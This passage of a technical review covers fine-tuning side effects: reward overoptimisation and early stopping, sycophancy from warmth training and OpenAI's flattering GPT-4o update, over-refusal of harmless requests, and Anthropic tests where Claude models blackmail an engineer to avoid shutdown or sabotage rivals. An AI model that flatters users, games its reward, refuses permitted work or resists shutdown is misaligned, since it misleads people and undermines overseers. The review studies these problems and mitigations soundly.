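A developer can count $M$ but can't observe $p$, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 4.1 nats if $p$ is 0.0001 and 11.0 nats if $p$ is 0.1. The other unknown, σ, doesn't affect the budget, but without it a developer can't tell how much real improvement the last few nats would bring. Aouad's team also found that the true rewards didn't follow a bell curve on any of the four prompts they examined.

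The bound is also an upper limit that never decreases. It shows that moving beyond $\log(1+2pM)$ nats can't raise the best achievable gain, but it doesn't show how quickly a flawed proxy will start doing damage.

Both of the team's methods select among answers that the original model wrote, and nobody in the experiment trained a language model by reinforcement learning or DPO. Training also changes a model in ways unrelated to reward, which increase KL divergence without improving either score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to overoptimise it, and they warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. A budget of 8.7 nats that suits best-of-n might therefore stop a PPO run long before its peak.

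In both studies, a reward model stood in for the human. Gao's team notes that reward models may share errors. If they do, a proxy would look safer in these experiments than it would with real people. People's choices can also differ from what they want, and experiments that replace people with a model can't capture that difference.

Even a perfect measure of what people prefer would leave out most of what a developer wants to protect. In these experiments, the true reward is the quality of answers to a particular set of prompts, and a model could reach its highest true reward after losing much of its ability in French. KL divergence on the new task only roughly predicts such forgetting.

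*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open post-training recipe from Amazon, shows how loosely reward and capability are connected. The team trained against one reward model using several different sets of prompts. Unfiltered HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. With prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team finally used HH-RLHF with its defective examples removed, and the benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

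### Penalties, ensembles and early stopping

Most developers set a fixed KL penalty and hope it keeps the model in a safe region. In Gao's experiments, the penalty did little more than stop the run sooner. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the true score unchanged. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to other settings. The same penalty can also let some models move further than others. In the DPO study, small models moved much further than large ones at the same β.

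Replacing KL with another divergence changes which shifts from the original model are penalised most. The chi-squared divergence, for example, averages the ratio of new to old probability, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. Going from 100 to 1,000 answers in best-of-n raises KL from 3.6 to 5.9 nats but raises chi-squared from about 49 to 499. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalises a model much more heavily for concentrating its probability on a few answers. Someone must still choose the penalty's strength, and neither Gao's curves nor the MIT bound helps, since both are in terms of KL.

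A developer can try to reduce the proxy's errors with a reward ensemble, training several reward models and using their average score or a more cautious combination, such as the lowest score. If the models' errors were independent and varied as much as true quality, averaging five models would raise the share of a score gain that reflects real improvement from one half to five sixths. But reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles helped, including one with the conclusion in its title that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

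Fresh comparisons can correct shared mistakes because people judge the model's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which they have tested.

Early stopping doesn't rely on any of this theory. The developer regularly evaluates the model on a measure other than the training reward and keeps the best checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates this for shared computing clusters by ending a run when its evaluation score has fallen twice in a row. In their tests, this rule caught 99.3% of the runs that were overoptimising and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at 65% of its planned length caught all the overoptimising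 runs but cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimising runs.

All of those runs were simulated, and they were close to the ideal case for this rule. The bad runs peaked clearly and then declined steadily, while the healthy ones kept rising apart from noise. Zhang's team acknowledges that the main thing their work lacks is a test on real training records.

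Real runs often level off, and the rule would then stop them by accident. If quality is constant and only noise moves the score, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and the rule would stop such a run 77% of the time over ten evaluations. That does no harm if the run has finished improving, but otherwise it loses any later improvement. In the simulations, the share of stopped runs that were truly overoptimising fell from 98.3% to 81.1% with the noisiest scores, which suggests the same problem. Comparing each checkpoint with the best one so far, question by question, is a safer trigger than two falls in the raw score.

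Frequent evaluation also matters. In the simulation, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

A little evidence from real training suggests that stopping training early can work better than a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of overoptimisation to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judged the result better than that of a run with a KL penalty, which had limited how much the model could improve. This comparison covered only one small, old model and used one judge.

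The evaluation has to be independent of the reward. Chang and colleagues tracked their model's score on prompts from outside the training set, but the same reward model gave those scores. New prompts can reveal that a model has only adapted to the training prompts, but an error in the reward model, such as scoring apologies too highly, will inflate the scores on both sets of prompts. A different judge or people should do the scoring, and tests of other abilities should run on the same checkpoints. It is better to go back to a saved checkpoint than to raise the penalty and continue, since it's unclear whether further training would reverse the damage from a weak penalty.

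### Where laboratories stop

Recent technical reports describe precautions, but none of the three considered here gives a general stopping rule.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used its least reliable reward, which came from preference models, for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last stage of reinforcement learning, because the developers found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking. The rest of the reward came from rule-based checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was right. The first stage had a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and every 400 steps the current model became the new reference. A penalty with a moving reference slows a model's drift from its starting point but doesn't limit the total drift.

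*Rufus-Air* follows similar reasoning. Only the last of its eight training stages uses a learned reward model. Chang's team released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of that stage but gives no rule for the choice. By then, the model's win rate had risen from 83.1% to 89.1% on a test of difficult chat prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Its score on Seal-0, a web search test that isn't among the benchmarks the team lists as monitored during this stage, fell from 54.0% to 51.4%, which may be noise.

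The developers of the open Olmo models treated the amount of DPO data as a setting to tune. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), stopping early is important for good results from preference training, so they tried several dataset sizes and learning rates, compared the results on their benchmarks and then questioned the best candidates by hand. Their longest reinforcement learning run, by contrast, ended because they ran out of computing power while scores were still improving. In that run, the 32-billion-parameter model trained for 750 steps before its first release and for 2,300 in total. Much of its reward came from programs that check answers, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

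The scores of the 7-billion-parameter version after each stage, averaged over three runs, show why one stopping point rarely suits every ability.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
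| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. If the differences are all real, a developer who cared most about science questions would have stopped after DPO and given up 12 points of instruction following. That choice depends on what the model is for, so a developer can't make it by setting a KL budget.

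## Changing tone, character and refusals

Training a model to sound friendlier can make it less accurate, even when none of the training is about facts and its scores on standard benchmarks stay the same. A model that learns to please people may also learn to agree with them when they are wrong.

### Warmth and factual accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured this effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close, supportive friend while keeping the facts the same. They then used SFT to train GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten conversations for two passes. For the open models, they used LoRA with the same low learning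 rate and small batch size that preserved old abilities in the tool-use experiment by Joshi and colleagues.

The team compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions, which the models answered in their own words. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the set, and the warm models did worse on all four.

| Test | Subject | Average rise in error rate |
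|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and false claims | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the average rise was 7.43 points. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes some of the answers. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model apologised for a mix-up that had never happened, told the user they were right, and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

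The size of the effect depended on what else the user wrote. When the team added a sentence expressing sadness to each question, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the added sentence expressed admiration or deference towards the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the team added a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the message was also emotional. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users' mistaken views. The paper's abstract reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

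Ibrahim and colleagues then tested other explanations. On MMLU and GSM8K, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals. Shorter answers tended to contain more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

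For the most informative control, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be concise and unemotional. Error rates for these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning itself probably didn't cause the damage. The cold models are also some evidence that mistakes in the training data didn't cause it. The team compared only 50 of the warm replies with the originals, so GPT-4o might have introduced mistakes into the others. But according to the 2025 version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by stripping the warmth from the warm ones. Most such mistakes would have carried over, yet the cold models didn't get noticeably worse.

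It's less clear which part of warmth reduces accuracy. The instructions for GPT-4o's rewrites called for a casual, friendly style, but also for validating the user's feelings and offering reassurance. A model could learn to agree with people from the validation and reassurance alone. A friendly style without validation might reduce accuracy less, but the study didn't test one.

Asking for warmth in the system prompt usually did less harm than training for it, and the effects were less consistent. It still wasn't a safe substitute, because performance fell by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B when users stated a wrong belief. The team suggests, but hasn't tested, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

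All five models date from 2024, and large developers may use training that balances the two qualities better. Messages that share something personal and ask a factual question may also be rare in practice. Still, a developer who changes a model's tone should add emotional remarks and false beliefs to the factual test questions, because testing with MMLU and GSM8K alone would have found no problem in four of these five models.

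### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already released a model with a similar problem. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough evidence of the problem to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

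OpenAI trained the update with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

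An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 10 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 8 and 9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and the rest on user ratings, the honest answer scores higher overall, 8.8 to 8.2. With 60% on the main signal, the flattering answer scores higher, 8.4 to 7.6. Only the weights have changed, and the user ratings may be useful in most other cases, since a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong.

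*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first account of the problem, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People may like an agreeable answer when they read it but be worse off for it later.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new model with those of users who still have the old one, and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The release process also had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B results than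 to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the extra flattery will then look like an improvement in a trial that uses their ratings. Scoring a model with the reward model used to train it causes the same problem.

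OpenAI said it would block a release over behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an early trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI gave no measurements of the sycophancy and no separate results for each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the user ratings contributed to it.

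More recent work suggests that targeted training can reduce sycophancy without an obvious loss of capability. In August 2026, Anthropic described experiments in which Claude agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, one at a time. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that lowered a fixed set of capability scores. In 98% of the proposals for sycophancy, the model trained on its own non-sycophantic answers. To get cleaner examples, the agents adjusted the model's internal activations to move it away from flattery as it wrote.

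Across the ten problems, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say general capability was largely preserved in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. But Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities outside the fixed set, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

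### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. A typical set of safety examples pairs dangerous requests with refusals. If the word "kill" appears only in requests that end in a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing any request that contains it, including a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. A model that refused everything would also fit such data perfectly. Developers can prevent this by adding harmless requests with similar wording, paired with helpful answers, so that the wording alone no longer predicts a refusal.

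Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. XSTest, which Sun and colleagues include among their safety benchmarks, measures it with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A developer needs the refusal rate on both sets, because a model can score perfectly on one of them by refusing everything or refusing nothing. AdvBench, which Ibrahim's team used to check refusals, contains only harmful requests, so it can't detect over-refusal.

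A low over-refusal rate can still affect many people. Suppose 1% of the requests to a product are harmful, and the model refuses 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it will correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 495, so 84% of its refusals will be mistakes. XSTest's prompts are deliberately confusing, so a model's over-refusal rate on them will usually be higher than in ordinary use. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a developer should also test a sample of real, harmless requests.

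The opposite error can occur too, since DPO on pairs of similar refusals can make a model refuse less often.

### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Long reasoning training can weaken refusals, as Ren and colleagues found, so a developer may need to add safety training afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this to open reasoning models with two kinds of safety data. One kind had safe answers with full chains of reasoning, and the other had refusals that all followed the same short thought. Both made the models safer but less accurate on reasoning benchmarks. The short refusals prevented more harmful answers but reduced accuracy much more.

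A plausible explanation is that the short examples taught the model both to refuse harmful requests and to stop thinking early. Stopping early would hurt most on hard mathematics. Longer examples preserve the habit of reasoning while changing its conclusion.

*LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) suggests that this trade-off may be avoidable. Reasoning models trained on refusals with LoRA became about as safe as models trained with full fine-tuning, while keeping nearly all of their reasoning ability. In CapTrack's experiments, by contrast, LoRA reduced forgetting but also reduced the gains, perhaps because law is harder to learn than refusing.

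How much capability a model loses in safety training therefore seems to depend heavily on how it is trained. The loss is likely to be large when the safety examples are short refusals and the training changes all the weights, and small when the examples keep the model's usual way of reasoning and the update is limited. Sun and colleagues treat interference between safety updates and existing abilities as one important cause, and use gradient projection to counter it. They also list other causes, including the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

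Badly calibrated refusals can look like a loss of reasoning ability. Suppose a model used to answer 75% of a benchmark's chemistry questions correctly, and after safety training it refuses 4% of all the questions because they mention toxic substances. If those questions were as easy for it as the rest, its accuracy falls by 3 points even though it reasons as well as before. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers, and recording how long the model reasons, would show whether it is refusing more or thinking less. Adding harmless chemistry questions to the training data should help with the refusals, while a model that stops thinking early probably needs safety examples with longer reasoning.

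### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Developers can't write training examples for situations that nobody anticipated. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. The test put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model, acting on its own with software tools, could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime.

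The team first generated tens of thousands of cases like those in the test, then ran SFT on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. This barely reduced the rate of misbehaviour. They then produced better answers by adding instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about ethics and act openly, and removed the instructions before training. These answers were more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong.

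| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and no threat of being shut down. Using about a twenty-eighth of the data, training on these examples worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases. The resulting model also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, while training on test-like cases improved the audit results much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on test-like cases,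 shows the same problem. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, close to the rate with no extra training.

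Kutasov's team also trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. These texts resemble pretraining data and contain no example conversations, but training on them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the environments targeted harmlessness, so the result doesn't show what happens after long training on mathematics or code. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents of this kind that described the intended behaviour differently.

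Anthropic's researchers are cautious about how far character training carries over. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which compared good and bad training methods on a limited set of tests. Kutasov's team had also seen a sign of incomplete learning. Their models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

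The main results in *Teaching Claude Why* concern behaviour and knowledge of the constitution, so they don't show whether the training reduced Claude's capabilities. The small size of the advice dataset is encouraging, but at three million tokens it is still larger than many of the fine-tuning sets that have caused damage elsewhere, so capability would need to be tested directly.

### When steering one value shifts others

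Character training can also change values that the developer meant to leave alone. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured these side effects using ten basic human values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, power and hedonism. They generated 29,568 combinations of a social scenario, a value and an action that supports or violates it. Models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after steering. The team then divided the average shift in each other value by the gain in the target:

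$$\text{relative side effect on } w = \frac{\text{average shift in } w}{|\text{gain in target } v|}$$

If steering raises security by 0.2 and lowers hedonism by 0.1, the side effect on hedonism is −0.5.

Averages can hide changes that cancel out. Steering might raise both hedonism and stimulation in half the scenarios and lower both in the other half, leaving the two averages unchanged. The team therefore also calculated how strongly the shifts in each pair of values correlate across scenarios, and combined the correlations into one number for the whole system. They call this coupling between values the value alignment tax. It treats coordinated changes as a drawback whether they are good or bad, on the grounds that they make a model harder to control precisely.

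Chen and Shen report that similar gains can come with very different amounts of coupling. Putting four examples in DeepSeek-V3.2's prompt to steer its attitude to power produced a gain of 0.11 and a coupling of 0.09. Two examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt produced a gain of 0.12 and a coupling of 0.14. But in the prompting experiments, coupling varied by at most 0.03 within each of the four models, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.02. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had almost the same coupling whether the gain was 0.2 or 0.8. The results therefore show differences between models more clearly than differences between the values a developer might steer.

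The size of the coupling is also hard to interpret. As printed, the formula includes each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1, so the result cannot be below 1, but the reported figures are all around 0.1. If the team left out those self-correlations, a coupling of 0.11 would mean a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values, which is very weak.

The measure covers only judgements about values, so a model could pass it and still have lost accuracy, as the warm models did. Developers can act more easily on the average shift in each value, because it shows which value changed and in which direction.

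## Telling a lost ability from a hidden one

When a tuned model fails a task it used to pass, it has often kept the ability but stopped using it. A developer can test for this by trying other prompts and, if those fail too, by retraining the model briefly to see how fast the ability returns. Failed prompts don't prove that the ability is gone, because the developer may not have found one that works.

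### Six checks

The developer should run each prompting check on the untuned model too, because a more helpful prompt may raise both scores.

| Check | If the score recovers | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any clear answer format | The scorer was rejecting right answers | The answers themselves have changed |
| Rephrase the prompt | The skill now depends on the wording | Other wordings may still work |
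| Add worked examples | The model had mistaken the task or the style of answer | The skill may be gone, or the model may have got worse at using examples |
| Sample many times | Right answers have become rare | They are too rare for that many samples to detect |
| Offer multiple-choice options | The model can pick out the answer but doesn't write it | The knowledge itself may be gone |
| Retrain briefly | The skill was hidden, provided that a control model learns it more slowly | The skill has probably eroded |

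Not all format problems come from strict scorers. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025), a model trained on GSM8K still reasoned coherently about multiple-choice questions but often failed to pick one of the options at the end.

A reasoning model may also stop reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tuned Qwen3 8B on chemistry answers that had no separate reasoning block. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 80%, and only 60% of its answers still contained a complete reasoning block. Those answers were right 98% of the time, so the rest must have been right only about 53% of the time. The model seems to reason as well as before but less often, although it may have kept reasoning mainly on the easier questions. Starting every answer with the marker that opens the reasoning block would help test this.

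Rewording a question once is a weak test of whether a model has lost a fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that models trained identically on the same new facts could differ in which requests retrieved them, depending on the forms of request they had trained on earlier. A more systematic method, used in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), is to give the model each question with several random sets of worked examples. A fact is "highly known" if the model always gets it right and "unknown" if it never does, with two grades in between. A fact that drops one grade after tuning has become harder to reach, while one that drops to "unknown" may be gone.

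A prompt with worked examples can fail to elicit a skill the model still has. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) tuned the model mT5 XXL on a true-or-false task and tested it on trivia questions with one worked example in the prompt. The model started giving "True/False" style answers at the very beginning of tuning.

If none of $n$ sampled answers is right, the model's true success rate is probably below $3/n$, so the rate could still be almost 5% after 64 failures. Repeated sampling is also useless for questions that are easy to guess, because random guessing among four options would succeed at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time.

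Multiple-choice scores often hold up better than written answers, so comparing the two can change the conclusion about whether an ability was lost. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions across all 12 fine-tuned models. With a constrained answer format, the same questions showed a gain of 1.7 points. The models still had the knowledge, though the loss would remain a problem for a product that needs long written answers.

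### When the model answers the wrong task

Much apparent forgetting seems to happen because a tuned model treats every prompt as part of its fine-tuning task. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. In one example, a tuned model replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. After tuning, the models recognised only 22.6% of non-food prompts as such, down from 98.8%. When meals were described in other languages, the models replied in the user's language 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. The team counts this as forgetting, but the models more likely learned to answer everything with a nutrition estimate in English.

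Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) gave early evidence that capability losses can be reversible. They restored capabilities that seemed lost by changing the prompt, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026).

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a model they trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. They taught it to answer questions about these people, such as where someone was born, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this second round of questions, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

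To find out whether the model still held the facts, Zheng's team retrained copies of it on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Copies saved in the first 150 steps of the new training recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and copies from the end of it recovered to 96%. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining must have restored access to facts that the model already held. The team calls this kind of apparent loss spurious forgetting.

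The paper also reports that training on irrelevant tasks can restore performance, but its main text gives less detail on this. When the team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in turn, accuracy on a task sometimes dropped, occasionally to zero, then rebounded during later training. In another experiment, training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten closely related examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, then raised the score to about 99%. That result alone can't show whether the ten refusals revived the old behaviour or taught it again.

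Palit and colleagues propose that if the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, early training shifts the model's internal states for old facts in a common direction, towards the new answers. In their account, the old facts stay distinct from one another, but the new answers now score higher than the old ones. Once the model has learned each new fact individually, the common shift stops helping and can shrink.

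The team saw this when they taught OLMo 2 1B facts about invented people. Recall of old facts collapsed, then recovered, even though the training never repeated them, and later slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts never recovered. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift probably stayed useful. In both cases, removing the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So even an ability that never returns during training may be mostly hidden rather than lost.

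Differences in format between training and test prompts don't explain every loss. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models fine-tuned with eight relevant documents in each prompt did worse when tested without relevant documents than models fine-tuned without any. Adding irrelevant documents to the test prompts made them look more like the training prompts, but gaps of 3.7 to 7.5 points remained.

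### Relearning speed and its control

Fast relearning suggests that a skill was hidden rather than lost only if a model that never had the skill learns it more slowly. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They pretrained small models on children's stories, some with plot twists, tuned them to stop writing twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The control model had seen no twists in pretraining. Two of the six tuned models started retraining at the same level as the control, so they are the fairest comparison. The table gives the share of stories with a twist.

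| Retraining steps | Tuned model A | Tuned model B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

All six tuned models scored higher than the control after 30 and 300 steps. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so testing only at that point would not have revealed the difference. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories. The size of any one gap is therefore uncertain.

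A model might also relearn a fact quickly because it has seen the names and the style of question before. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controlled for this by teaching Qwen2.5 1.5B invented facts and showing matched copies the same names and answers without the link between them. After further training on other facts had weakened the originals, the model relearned them faster than the copies learned them. But this saved only about 18% of the updates needed to learn a completely new fact, and the advantage had almost vanished after 16 updates. Without the copies for comparison, quick learning of new facts would have looked like recovery of old ones. The study covers one small model that had only partly forgotten the facts.

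A developer with a commercial model rarely has a copy that never learned a particular ability, such as translation. For separate facts, the developer can do without such a copy by retraining the model on half of the facts and testing it on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did. For a skill, the developer can retrain the model on examples that show the expected style of answer without teaching the skill itself.

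A hidden ability can also be lost if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on English and French, then trained it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representations of French began to degrade only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately when the team reintroduced it before that point, but relearning was much harder afterwards.

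In experiments with an artificial grammar, the team traced the two stages to different kinds of movement in the weights. With learning rate $\eta$, a steady push moves the weights a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, while random noise moves them only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The steps needed to cover a given distance are therefore

$$t_{\text{behaviour}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

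Halving the learning rate doubles the time before the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time before the representation does. Runs at three learning rates matched both predictions.

A model can keep an ability that most users can't get it to show. Thede and colleagues found that the changes most visible to users were in what models do by default. If one sentence in the system prompt restores a skill, the developer can add that sentence for everyone, but if recovery takes eight carefully chosen examples, most users will never see the skill again. It's worth recording both the score with ordinary prompts and the best score that any prompt achieves.

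### From a failed benchmark to a diagnosis

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) applies several of these checks to one loss of capability. Sheikh trained two copies of Qwen3.5 9B Base on the model's own correct mathematics solutions, a "drilled" copy on 579 solutions about eight times each and a comparison copy on 4,480 once each. Both then solved about 95% of 221 test problems when made to reason before answering. Sheikh next trained both copies on everyday instructions for 20 updates at a high learning rate.

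Afterwards, neither copy opened its reasoning block on its own, and the drilled copy scored 9.7 points lower than the comparison copy. Sheikh then started each answer inside the reasoning block. The comparison copy scored 94.7%, so its only problem was that it no longer started reasoning on its own. The drilled copy scored 59.3%, so it had another problem as well.

The drilled copy often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Adding "Wait" whenever it stopped early recovered 41% of its extra loss, and preventing it from ending its turn before it had closed the reasoning block recovered 43%. Sheikh had decided in advance that recovering less than half would count as lost ability, so at this stage he classified the skill as lost. Sampling couldn't overturn that result because he took only four answers per problem, and a model that solves a problem 20% of the time would fail all four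 tries 41% of the time.

Retraining did overturn it. Five updates on correct solutions to new problems closed 98% of the gap between the two copies. The same training barely changed the comparison copy, so those updates weren't simply improving mathematics in general. Sheikh also retrained the drilled copy on reasoning about everyday requests, which involved almost no mathematics, and 20 updates again closed 98% of the gap. That training can't have retaught the mathematics, so the drilled copy must have kept it.

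The experiment had no control model that had never learned mathematics, but another of Sheikh's experiments gives a rough idea of how long a new skill takes to learn. The base model solved only 0.2% of problems that involved multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. After 140 updates on worked solutions, copies trained in the same two ways solved 37.9% and 66.3%.

The diagnosis is therefore a hidden ability, though the size of the loss is less certain, since the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points in repeats with other drilled sets. Neither nudge recovered even half of what the drilled copy had lost, so its users will keep getting wrong answers until someone retrains it.

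## Preventing losses and repairing them

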